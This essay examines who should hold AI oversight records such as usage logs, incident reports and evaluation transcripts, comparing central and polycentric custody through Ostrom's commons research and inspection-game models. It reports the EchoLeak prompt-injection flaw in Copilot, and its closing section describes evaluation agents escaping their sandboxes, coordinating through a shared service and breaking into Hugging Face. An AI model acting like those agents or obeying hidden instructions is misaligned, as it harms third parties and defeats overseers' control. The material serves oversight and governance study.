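# Who should hold AI oversight records: centralized and polycentric custody of usage logs, incident data and test results

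## What AI oversight records are and what it means to hold them

AI oversight records are data that people can use to work out what an AI system did, what harm it caused and how it performed in tests. They matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and for the developers that train those models. The three main kinds are logs of what models do and how people use them, reports of incidents, and the results of evaluations, or tests of a model. Regulators, courts and researchers rely on all three, as do investigators of events such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

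Holding such a record, or having custody of it, means possessing it and having the power to decide who may read, copy, withhold or delete it. A custodian can therefore limit what others find out, including about the custodian. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a related difficulty in shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where communities had to make sure their own guards acted honestly.

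### Logs, incident reports and test results

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "log" for any record that people generate by using an AI system. A log can contain the user's prompts, the model's replies and written reasoning, the commands it sends to other software, the results that come back, and details such as timestamps and error codes. Data that a system records automatically about its own operation is also called telemetry.

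*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) gives an invented example of a programming log from an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. At 08:51:02 on 8 April 2026, a programmer tells the agent to limit how often other software can call a company's ordering service. Later entries show the agent's reasoning, a command to write a file named rate_limit.py, and a reply reporting that the work is done. The log also records a session number, the name and version of the program running the agent, and both the model the programmer requested and the model that answered. None of this appears in the finished code, so someone who suspects that a hidden instruction or an unapproved model altered the code would need the log to find out.

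Incident data are reports and evidence about events in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary set for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences, which would explain why Copilot followed the instructions. Without this material, outsiders have no good way to judge whether the fix was adequate.

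Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and a description of its tools, while the developer keeps the complete logs and gives them to investigators on request. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft form for such reports. The person reporting marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, names the model and who was affected, and lists suspected causes. Later reports fill in the rest. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. Older high-risk industries collect these routinely.

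An evaluation produces a score and a transcript, which is a log of the test session. Reading the transcripts can reveal faults in the test that distort the score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reread the transcripts of 13 models on a test in which the model plays an airline's customer service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that a model can be expected to complete five times out of five. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

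The researchers checked each fault by hand, though they began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, and removing hard tasks raises any average. The two averages imply that the models passed the discarded half of the test less than 2% of the time, so that half measured very little. The transcripts also showed that customers who pushed for an exception got GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

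Refusals cause a similar problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model couldn't do those tasks, though it might do them if a user phrased the request differently. A custodian who releases the scores but not the transcripts therefore withholds most of the evidence.

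### Who produces the records today

The developer normally holds the first copy of a log because every prompt passes through computers that the developer owns or rents to run the model. OpenAI's documentation for programmers states that the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and that these may include prompts, responses and the verdicts of automated classifiers. The developer therefore also has more data about incidents. When a user complains about a conversation, the developer can look up the logs behind it, while the user has only what appeared on the screen. Whoever runs an evaluation holds the first copy of the results, so the developer holds those from its internal tests and an outside body such as the AI Security Institute holds those from its own.

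*Right to History* (2026) points out that when an agent runs on a person's own hardware, no provider controls the log, and the user becomes provider, operator and overseer at once. Models whose weights anyone can download raise the same issue on a larger scale, since the developer may never learn who is running them.

Formal duties fall mostly on the organisations that hold the records. Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and standards make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems mainly responsible for monitoring (a deployer is an organisation that uses a model, for instance in its own product). *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that in the European Union, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs that are under their control and report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. Users, auditors, researchers and public incident databases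 provide further information from outside these organisations.

Those outside signals are important, even though they are informal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also compared the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, described any way to trace outputs after they leave the developer's systems. The comparison covers only public documents, so some companies may do more than they disclose.

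The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no agreement on how to divide the work. For its report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants. They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays available
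- human factors, which concern how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and policies
- large-scale impacts on society

Their list of open questions includes "Who is responsible for monitoring?" and who should put things right after an incident. The categories suggest why agreement is difficult. A cloud host can see an outage and a deployer can see a customer being misled, but they don't necessarily see each other's data, and the developer may see only the text that passed between them. Logging across such a chain is fragmented, according to Rao and colleagues, and the parties have few reasons to combine their logs. Workshop participants complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one reviewed paper warned that privacy law can forbid a company to share activity logs without consent. The NIST report collects expert opinion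 and does not measure how common each obstacle is, but it leaves little doubt that records are now held by whoever happens to run the computer they are on.

### The powers within custody

Custody is a bundle of powers, and a body can hold some of them without the others. Collecting means deciding what the system records, and storing means keeping the copy. Reading a log means seeing its contents, while querying it means getting only an answer computed from them, such as a count or a warning. Custody also includes the powers to redact parts of a record, publish it and delete it.

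A scheme that OpenAI announced in August 2026 splits these powers over a single log between OpenAI and its customer. Under zero data retention agreements with some business customers, OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. This makes it hard to notice misuse that unfolds over many conversations, as when someone asks about a company's software flaws one day and about evading its security tools another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing that is meant to solve this problem. Either the customer stores the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them and only the customer holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's automated systems search the conversations for suspicious patterns. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to show them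 more. Images that might depict child sexual abuse are an exception. OpenAI keeps them for manual review and is legally required to report such material.

In this arrangement, OpenAI can run queries on records that its staff cannot read, and the customer controls disclosure. This protects a hospital's patient files from curious OpenAI employees, but it also means that the customer holds the evidence even when it is the suspect.

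The power to delete records can also be split. Business customers can delete conversations through OpenAI's compliance service, though OpenAI may keep the data for up to 30 more days. They cannot use the service to delete OpenAI's internal audit or security logs.

Anthropic, a rival developer, at first instead required business customers of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company calls the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but concedes that customers would dislike it. Anthropic applies its data terms wherever it offers these models, including on other companies' clouds, so AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Fable 5 as unavailable until the customer turns on a setting called "provider_data_share".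 Amazon runs the service and the customer supplies the data, but Anthropic sets the condition for access. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that by early September Anthropic was retreating from the requirement after businesses objected, and that it promised a new system that would eventually give them the privacy of zero retention. Neither company mentions a regulator in its account of these changes. The two developers and their customers decided how much evidence of misuse would exist and who could see it.

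### Centralized, multi-stakeholder and federated custody

Proposals to assign custody more deliberately fall into three broad types. Under centralized custody, one body, usually a regulator, holds the records and controls access to them. Under multi-stakeholder custody, the holder is accountable to several groups, such as companies, government and civil society. Under federated custody, the records stay with several holders, who answer queries or publish proofs under common rules. Private Safety Processing resembles federated custody in its technology, but it lacks common rules because OpenAI designs the system, chooses the queries and acts on the answers.

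A polycentric system has several decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, where no organisation controls the whole chain from computing hardware to finished product, and each centre has its own means of influence and watches the others. The term describes who makes decisions and does not specify where the data are stored. A regulator in a polycentric system could keep every incident report in one database, provided that courts, auditors and legislators could each challenge what it did with them. A company that spreads its logs over ten data centres under one chief executive has distributed storage but a single decision centre. Usage of such terms varies, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, uses "federated" for organisations that run agents under a shared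 framework, wherever their records are.

### Capture risk, reliability and resistance to abuse

Three tests help to compare these arrangements. One is capture risk, the risk that a custodian or monitor comes to serve those it watches, or another narrow interest, instead of its public purpose. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a new oversight unit for frontier AI and treats capture by established companies as a danger to that unit. It suggests waiting periods before staff move between the unit and industry, panels drawn from several groups, and in-house technical experts. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues for dispersal instead, because many veto points make central manipulation harder. That is plausible, but the paper presents it as a theoretical advantage and leaves measurement to future work. Several weak custodians who depend on the same industry for money and staff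 might be no harder to capture than one strong custodian.

Reliability concerns whether the records are complete, accurate and available when someone needs them. Most AI agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Regulators and standards bodies are converging on a stricter baseline, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises as automatic, comprehensive and tamper-evident logging. Tamper-evident means that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. A digital signature is one way to make a log tamper-evident, but it guards only against edits, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge. It does not stop anyone from deleting the whole log, and it cannot show that the log was complete or true when someone signed it. Retention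 periods may also be too short. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that a six-month minimum may run out before anyone recognises an attack that an intruder planted in small steps.

Resistance to abuse concerns what a hostile insider, a government or a thief could do with the records. Logs of conversations can reveal illnesses, business plans and political views. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data even after names had been removed. Governments pose a distinct problem because they can often compel access. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* acknowledges that a state could misuse the reporting powers it proposes, and would limit what officials may use the data for, how much they collect and how many years the powers last.

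A custody arrangement that reduces one risk can increase another. Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian of a log has a 10% chance of suppressing its copy and a 10% chance of leaking it, and that custodians act independently. With two copies, the chance of losing both is 1%, but the chance that at least one leaks is 19%. With three, the chances are 0.1% and about 27%. For *n* copies with a suppression risk *s* and a leak risk *l*, the chance of losing every copy is *s*ⁿ and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *l*)ⁿ. Real custodians are seldom independent. One court order or software flaw may reach all of them, in which case the extra copies add exposure but little safety.

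Dividing the powers within custody can soften the conflict. An outside body might hold only a digest of each log, a short string of characters computed from the log's contents. Altering a log would change its digest, so the developer could no longer rewrite one unnoticed. A thief who stole the digests would learn almost nothing about the conversations. If the developer deleted a log, however, the outside body could prove that the record had existed but not what it contained.

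## What commons research found about who watches the monitors

An outside body that holds digests of a developer's logs is in effect a guard, and guards can shirk, take bribes or lose their jobs for being too thorough. Communities that share water, pasture and timber faced this problem centuries ago. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined how some of these communities kept order with their own guards. She studied common-pool resources, which many people draw on and where each person's use leaves less for the rest.

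A farmer who spends the night watching a canal loses sleep and may make an enemy, while everyone along the canal benefits from the water he protects, so each farmer would prefer that somebody else did the watching. Ostrom quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who wrote that "punishment almost invariably is costly to the punisher" although its benefits spread across the group. The group could pay people to watch, but someone would have to raise the money and check that they earn it, and each member would again prefer to leave that to others. Without monitoring, nobody can credibly promise to follow the rules, which leaves little reason to draw them up, so by this reasoning self-governing commons should hardly exist.

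Economists had two standard explanations for why anyone would monitor others. The owner of a firm monitors the staff because the owner keeps the profit, and a ruler monitors subjects because the ruler keeps the taxes. Ostrom objected that competition disciplines the owner, but nothing similar pushes a ruler towards efficient institutions. She also called external coercion "at times a sleight-of-hand solution", because theorists who rely on an outside enforcer tend not to explain the enforcer's motive. The objection applies to any regulator with a legal right to inspect AI logs, since the right alone gives its staff no reason to read them.

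### Guards who answer to the users

From long-lived commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, Ostrom derived eight design principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems:

1. Clear boundaries define the resource and the people who may use it.
2. Rules for use and upkeep fit local conditions.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
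5. Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. Several nested layers of organisation share the work.

Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors "who actively audit CPR conditions and appropriator behavior" and who "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators". CPR stands for common-pool resource, and appropriators are the people who take water, grass or timber from it. On an irrigation canal, for example, the monitors check both the canal's condition and the farmers' conduct, and they answer to the farmers or are farmers themselves. Ostrom described her list of principles as "quite speculative" and declined to call them necessary for success. She drew the list from commons that had survived, so it can't by itself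 show how many failed commons also had accountable monitors.

Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, has one of the shared pastures that have survived. Families there own their fields but share the summer pasture. A regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. A local official, the *Gewalthaber*, fined anyone who exceeded the quota and kept half of each fine. Checking the quota took little extra work because the village already counted each family's cows to divide the summer's cheese. A family that hid a cow would have lost the cheese from it. The local cattle owners all belong to an association that elects its officials at an annual meeting, so the officials who impose fines are accountable to voters who know the herd.

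In Valencia, on Spain's dry eastern coast, the stakes and the risk of violence were higher. Farmers on each of seven canals elect a syndic, or chief executive, every second or third year. The syndic must own and farm land on the canal. He appoints ditch-riders to patrol it, and the farmers pay them. When water is short, farms take it in a fixed order, and each farmer may keep his gate open for as long as he needs if he wastes nothing. The next farmer has to wait nearby or he misses his turn, so he can watch both the farmer ahead of him and the ditch-rider without going out of his way.

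The syndic watches the ditch-riders and can lose his own post if he shares out the water unfairly. A farmer with a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The judges are the syndics of the canals, but the syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision. Many spectators attend the hearings, and no lawyers take part. The court records its decisions but not its proceedings, so there is no official record of what the parties argued.

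Castellón ran its irrigation in a similar way, and the historian Thomas Glick studied its books of fines, which list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The syndic took two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third, though most fines were only a few pennies. Ostrom used the books to estimate how often people stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 in total, against about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. If guards had missed three thefts for every one they caught, the rate would still be only about 3%.

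The estimate is impressive, but the books behind it, like any custodian's records, contain only what someone noticed and chose to report. If a guard let a friend off, the theft would go unrecorded and the farmer would be counted as honest.

Ostrom resolves the puzzle by arguing that theorists had overestimated the effort of watching and overlooked its rewards. A rotation puts the person with the most to lose from cheating beside the person most tempted to cheat. Guards earn money and standing, and can lose both. Even an unpaid watcher learns how many neighbours obey the rules, which is useful to anyone willing to obey as long as most others do. Ostrom thinks most farmers on a working canal are like this.

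### Why a larger fine may not reduce cheating

The inspection game, a standard model of enforcement, helps separate these influences. In the model, a user who cheats gains *g* but pays a fine *f* if a guard inspects. Inspecting costs the guard *c*, and each catch earns the guard *r*. The fine is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting.

| | Guard inspects | Guard does not inspect |
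|---|---|---|
| User cheats | User gets *g* − *f*; guard gets *r* − *c* | User gets *g*; guard gets 0 |
| User complies | User gets 0; guard gets −*c* | User gets 0; guard gets 0 |

If guards always inspected, nobody would cheat. Guards would then have no reason to spend effort on inspections and would stop, which would make cheating worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which guards and potential cheaters both act unpredictably and neither side can gain by changing how often it inspects or cheats.

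If guards inspect with probability *p*, a cheater gains *g* − *pf* on average and an honest user gains nothing, so users are indifferent between cheating and complying when *p* = *g*/*f*. If users cheat with probability *q*, an inspection earns a guard *qr* − *c* on average, so guards are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when *q* = *c*/*r*. With *g* = 10, *f* = 40, *c* = 1 and *r* = 5, guards inspect 25% of the time and users cheat 20% of the time.

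If the fine doubles to 80, guards inspect half as often, 12.5% of the time, and users still cheat 20% of the time. The fine does not appear in the formula for cheating because guards respond to a higher fine by inspecting less often. Rauhut contrasts this with Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, in which heavier punishment means less crime. Becker's criminal decides under fixed conditions, whereas in the inspection game the guard also makes decisions.

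The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to the result in 1989 and used it to criticise policy analysis that treats enforcers as a fixed part of the environment. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judge that his criticism still holds after the many replies to it. They also built similar models of irrigation, in which a farmer may steal water and the neighbours or a guard may check.

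The rate of cheating is independent of the fine only if the guard's reward is also independent of it. Törbel's official kept half the fine, so *r* = *f*/2 and the rate of cheating becomes 2*c*/*f*. With an inspection cost of 1, a fine of 10 gives 20% cheating and a fine of 40 gives 5%. At Castellón the accuser received a third, which would make the rate 3*c*/*f*. But the fines there were tiny, which should have made guards lazy and theft common. If the recorded rate is roughly right, something other than money kept theft down.

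The effort of watching, *c*, is a plausible candidate. If a farmer is already standing at the gate, *c* is close to zero. With *r* still at 5, a *c* of 0.04 gives a cheating rate of 0.8%. These figures are illustrative and aren't evidence about medieval Spain, but they show how strongly easy inspection can substitute for a large reward. The model also leaves out reputation because it treats each encounter separately, whereas farmers on a canal met the same neighbours for decades.

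With rich offenders, the size of the fine also matters. If the gain from cheating exceeds it, the user cheats every time, even under constant inspection.

### Bribes and the second monitor

So far, the worst a guard could do was fail to watch. Now suppose a guard who catches a cheater can take a bribe *b* and report nothing. If the cheater's fine is 40 and the guard's reward for reporting is 5, any bribe between 5 and 40 leaves both better off than an honest report would.

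The outcome depends on the size of the bribe. At a bribe of 8, cheating brings the user 10 and costs at most 8, so the user cheats every time, and the guard inspects every time to collect. The user is in effect paying a toll instead of a fine, and the guard now has an interest in the offence continuing, which is a small case of capture. At a bribe of 20, the same algebra as before has the guard inspecting half of the time and the user cheating 5% of the time. This is less cheating than under the honest guard, because the bribe pays the guard more than the official reward does. In both cases the book of fines stays empty, so someone who had only the book couldn't tell whether everyone was cheating or no one was.

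A second monitor can change the guard's calculation in two ways. First, it can penalize laziness. Suppose the neighbours notice a quarter of the thefts that the guard misses, and each time the guard loses 60, perhaps because the job is at risk. The guard then loses an average of 15 per missed theft, on top of the forgone reward of 5, and the rate of cheating falls from 1/5 to 1/20.

The other concerns bribes. The most that a user and a guard can gain together by hiding a fine is *f* − *r*, or 35 in the example. If a second monitor uncovers bribes with probability *d* and the guard then loses *L*, bribery stops being profitable once *dL* exceeds 35. If the monitor uncovers a quarter of bribes, the penalty must be above 140. If the guard keeps half of the fine, as in Törbel, the possible gain falls to 20 and the penalty only has to be above 80. Letting the guard keep the whole fine would remove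 any gain from a bribe, but the guard could then earn as much from a false accusation as from a true one. A village that pays its guards this way needs a court where the accused can contest the charge.

Most of the Japanese villages in Ostrom's account, which draws on the political scientist Margaret McKean, hired "detectives" to patrol the common land on horseback in pairs. Villagers thought it proper for a detective to demand cash and sake from an intruder and keep them. The village separately confiscated the illegal harvest and charged the intruder to get tools and horses back. This came close to legalising bribes, but it made secret deals less attractive because detectives could profit openly.

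Such arrangements come under strain when the offenders are important people. A former detective in the village of Hirano recalled finding a group of 30 intruders on closed land, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables and believed the headman had set the opening date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake. It is unclear from the story whether this was a sensible response to a bad rule or deference to powerful neighbours.

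Someone must also pay and check a second monitor. If an auditor pays 2 to investigate a guard and earns 10 for exposing a bribe, the inspection game repeats between auditor and guard, and guards take bribes a fifth of the time. Another auditor above the first would face the same problem. Valencia avoided an endless series of auditors because the farmers, whose own water was at stake, checked the officials who checked them.

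During a severe drought in Shiwa, guards were as tempted as everyone else to break the dikes and steal water, so the village stopped using specialised guards. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended, each watching the rest.

### Evidence from other forests and fisheries

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) analysed 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's principles directly or indirectly, and found good support for them overall. They proposed splitting the fourth principle into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource, since a community may police fishing boats without counting the fish. The review covers far more places than Ostrom's book did, which makes it less likely that the principles describe only a few lucky villages. However, it relies mostly on case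 studies by researchers who chose their sites and defined success in different ways.

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Members played a game for money that revealed whether they would cooperate when others did, and the researchers compared the results with surveys of patrolling and with the state of each group's forest. Groups with more of these conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and monitoring was an important way they protected them. This fits Ostrom's account, in which people follow the rules and monitor others on condition that others follow the rules too. However, the researchers did not assign people to groups at random, so a well-run forest may also have made its members more cooperative.

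Theoretical work suggests that hired guards and mutual watching fail in different ways. In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni compare a commons where users punish one another with one where a tax on users funds guards. In their model, people gradually switch to the strategy with the highest payoff. Guards can sustain moderate use of the resource under a wider range of conditions, but they can also stabilise a state in which paid enforcement continues while everyone overuses the resource.

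Mutual punishment has limits. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), notes that users without an organisation have few ways to punish offenders. Often they can only stop cooperating themselves, which hurts honest users as well as the offender. Neighbours may also be too forgiving. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanoka took wood illegally, and inspectors who saw it kept quiet out of sympathy. The forest survived because people took only what they desperately needed, but an official tally of offences would have been worthless.

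### Polycentric governance and the case against it

Each of Valencia's seven canals has its own management, and the canals' syndics meet to deal with shared problems such as seasonal shortages. Local, regional and national governments stand above the canals. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called this kind of arrangement polycentric in a 1961 article on American cities, *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. The article argued that competition, contracts and ways of resolving conflict could make the overlapping towns, school districts and water boards around a big city function as a system. Many reformers at the time saw these units as a muddle that one large government should replace.

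Part of the argument was that no single size of government suits every service, because a neighbourhood can look after a playground but not a river basin. Another part was that a government can decide to provide a service without producing it itself. Small cities in Los Angeles County, for example, could buy policing from the county and still decide how much they wanted.

The main attraction of polycentric oversight is redundancy. Elinor Ostrom observed that when users keep watching the guards and each other, the failure of one check does not lead more and more people to cheat. Several centres can also try different rules and copy what works. *Global digital data governance* (Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte, 2024) extends the approach to data, which cross borders and fall under many authorities at once. It includes a study by Wenlong Li and Dan Yang of how European data protection authorities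 work together. The study lists seven investigations between 2021 and 2022 into Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software.

When seven authorities investigate the same company, they may have more chances to catch a fault, or they may just repeat each other's work. Each authority needs its own experts, and each may hold back because it assumes another will act. A wealthy company can afford lawyers in all seven places, while a small privacy group may struggle to follow even one case. Many centres therefore won't necessarily check one another. They need information about each other's work and a way to resolve contradictory orders, and both tend to require an institution that covers all of them.

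The evidence on when such systems succeed is also thin. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) identifies critical gaps in the research and proposes a framework that follows context, operations, outcomes and feedback over time. Without that sort of evidence, it is hard to tell a polycentric system that corrects its mistakes from one that is merely fragmented, because the two could have the same organisational chart.

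### Would one central AI institution do better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international institutions to address the question in their title, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They study treaties and agencies rather than databases, but a custodian of records would have many of the same strengths and weaknesses.

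A central authority can prevent contradictory rules. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Climate and ozone policy conflicted for decades, until governments amended the treaty. Separate custodians of AI records could face a similar conflict if one had to delete old conversations to protect privacy while another had to keep them to investigate accidents.

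A central body is also cheaper to staff and to take part in. Cihon and colleagues note that fragmented organisations must each hire scarce machine learning specialists, and that meetings scattered around the world shut out civil society groups with small budgets. The shortage of specialists may be the strongest argument for centralising AI logs, since few public bodies have the expertise to read transcripts well.

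However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. By the time a global custodian decided what a log should contain, developers might have changed what their systems record. A central body may also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept.

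A central institution may be brittle. It can fail to adapt, and an ineffective one can block better attempts. A decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all of its parts broke at once. Whether centralisation makes capture more likely is harder to judge. Cihon and colleagues argue that a single institution lowers lobbyists' costs by giving them a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they also argue that when there are many forums, powerful actors are better able than weak ones to send people to all of them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a lobby lacks money or access, and the leading AI companies have both.

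Fragmentation also allows "forum shopping", in which governments or companies take an issue to whichever institution suits them. States have used it to move difficult subjects to bodies with little authority, and the most successful forum shoppers have usually been powerful. But campaigners have also used it to escape deadlock, as when supporters of a landmine ban negotiated a separate treaty. With AI oversight records, a developer could report incidents to the most lenient regulator, and a whistleblower turned away by one office could go to another.

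Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing institutions conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise, and suggest safeguards such as expiry dates and periodic renegotiation. Their historical cases show that each of these dangers is real, but not how often it occurs, because the paper does not compare success rates between centralised and fragmented regimes. The paper does give a reason to consider each power of custody separately, since shared expertise favours central analysis of logs, while the danger of capture weighs most heavily against letting one body decide alone what to delete.

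### How far the commons analogy reaches

Coyle (2020), in *Common governance of data*, points out that one person's use of a traditional commons leaves less for others, whereas people can reuse data without depleting them. She therefore calls the data commons a metaphor rather than an analytical construct, though she thinks Ostrom's principles are the right place to start. A hundred investigators can read the same incident report without using it up, so its custodian doesn't need to ration it the way a syndic rations water.

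Some things around the data do run out. A leaked conversation can't be made confidential again, and a developer that obtains secret test questions can spoil the test by training a model on the answers. Qualified readers also have limited attention. Producing honest records poses the same problem as the night watch on the canal, because a developer that reports its own near miss faces embarrassment and legal risk while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit. AI oversight therefore shares the monitoring problem found in commons research, though mostly not the overuse problem.

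*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) translates all eight principles for groups that govern a shared set of data. Under the fourth principle, monitoring covers how people produce the data (including checks on its integrity and quality), who gets access to it and what they do with it. Users take an active part in the monitoring. This works for a group such as patients who pool their medical records, because the members supply the data, use it and suffer if someone misuses it.

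On a Valencian canal, the farmers being monitored are also the people harmed by cheating, so guards who answer to the farmers answer to the victims. Frontier AI lacks that overlap. The closest equivalent of the farmers would be the developers, who do the risky work and produce the logs. A monitor accountable to them would meet the fourth principle as worded but come close to the definition of capture. To serve the principle's purpose, the monitor would have to answer to those who bear the harm, including people who have never used a chatbot.

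Those people seldom choose the monitors. They can vote for a government that appoints a regulator, but this gives them much less control than a farmer has over a syndic he helped to elect and can watch from his field. A later restatement of Ostrom's list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, requires only that monitors be "at least partially" accountable to the users. This looser wording allows for a board with seats for both developers and the public, but it doesn't specify how many seats are enough.

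The number of participants also matters. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and no single one could have withheld the guards' pay or drafted the rules alone. By contrast, a handful of developers build the most capable AI models and employ many of the people who understand them. In terms of the inspection game, these developers may gain more from hiding a serious incident than they would lose from any fine a court would impose, and their logs are expensive for an outsider to inspect. Small, graduated penalties suit a neighbour who takes water out of turn in a dry week, but they are less reassuring where a single failure could be very damaging, as it could when every man in Shiwa had to go out to the dikes.

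Coyle adds that Ostrom studied small groups, in which people could see what their neighbours did and shame them for it. At the scale of the data economy, people have to rely on institutions they can trust. Like the next farmer in the rotation, a rival developer has a reason to watch, since it loses if a competitor cuts corners. But it cannot see the competitor's logs, and it may not want closer inspection of the whole industry.

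Publishing records can restore some of the mutual monitoring that is lost as a group grows. In Alicante, where farmers trade rights to water by the hour, the irrigation organisation posts an account of the last rotation outside the tavern, listing each irrigator and the amount they received. Any farmer can use it to check on the people who run the canal. A custodian of AI logs couldn't publish users' conversations, but it could publish who had asked to read them, which requests it had refused and how many records it had deleted. Since the custodian would also write that list, the people who made the requests would need to be free to publish their own.

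## OpenAI's logs of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI, whose conduct was in question, held most of the evidence: its AI agents' transcripts, the messages the agents had left for one another, and the models themselves. It invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, to examine some of this material on its premises. Hugging Face kept its own security logs, so outsiders can compare parts of OpenAI's account with a record OpenAI did not control.

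### The attack and the missed warnings

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified flaw in a program into a working break-in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in a sandbox that should have isolated it from the internet and from the other agents. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

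The agents came across each other through Artifactory, a service they could install software from, and began using it as a message board on 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on parts of Hugging Face's live system and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

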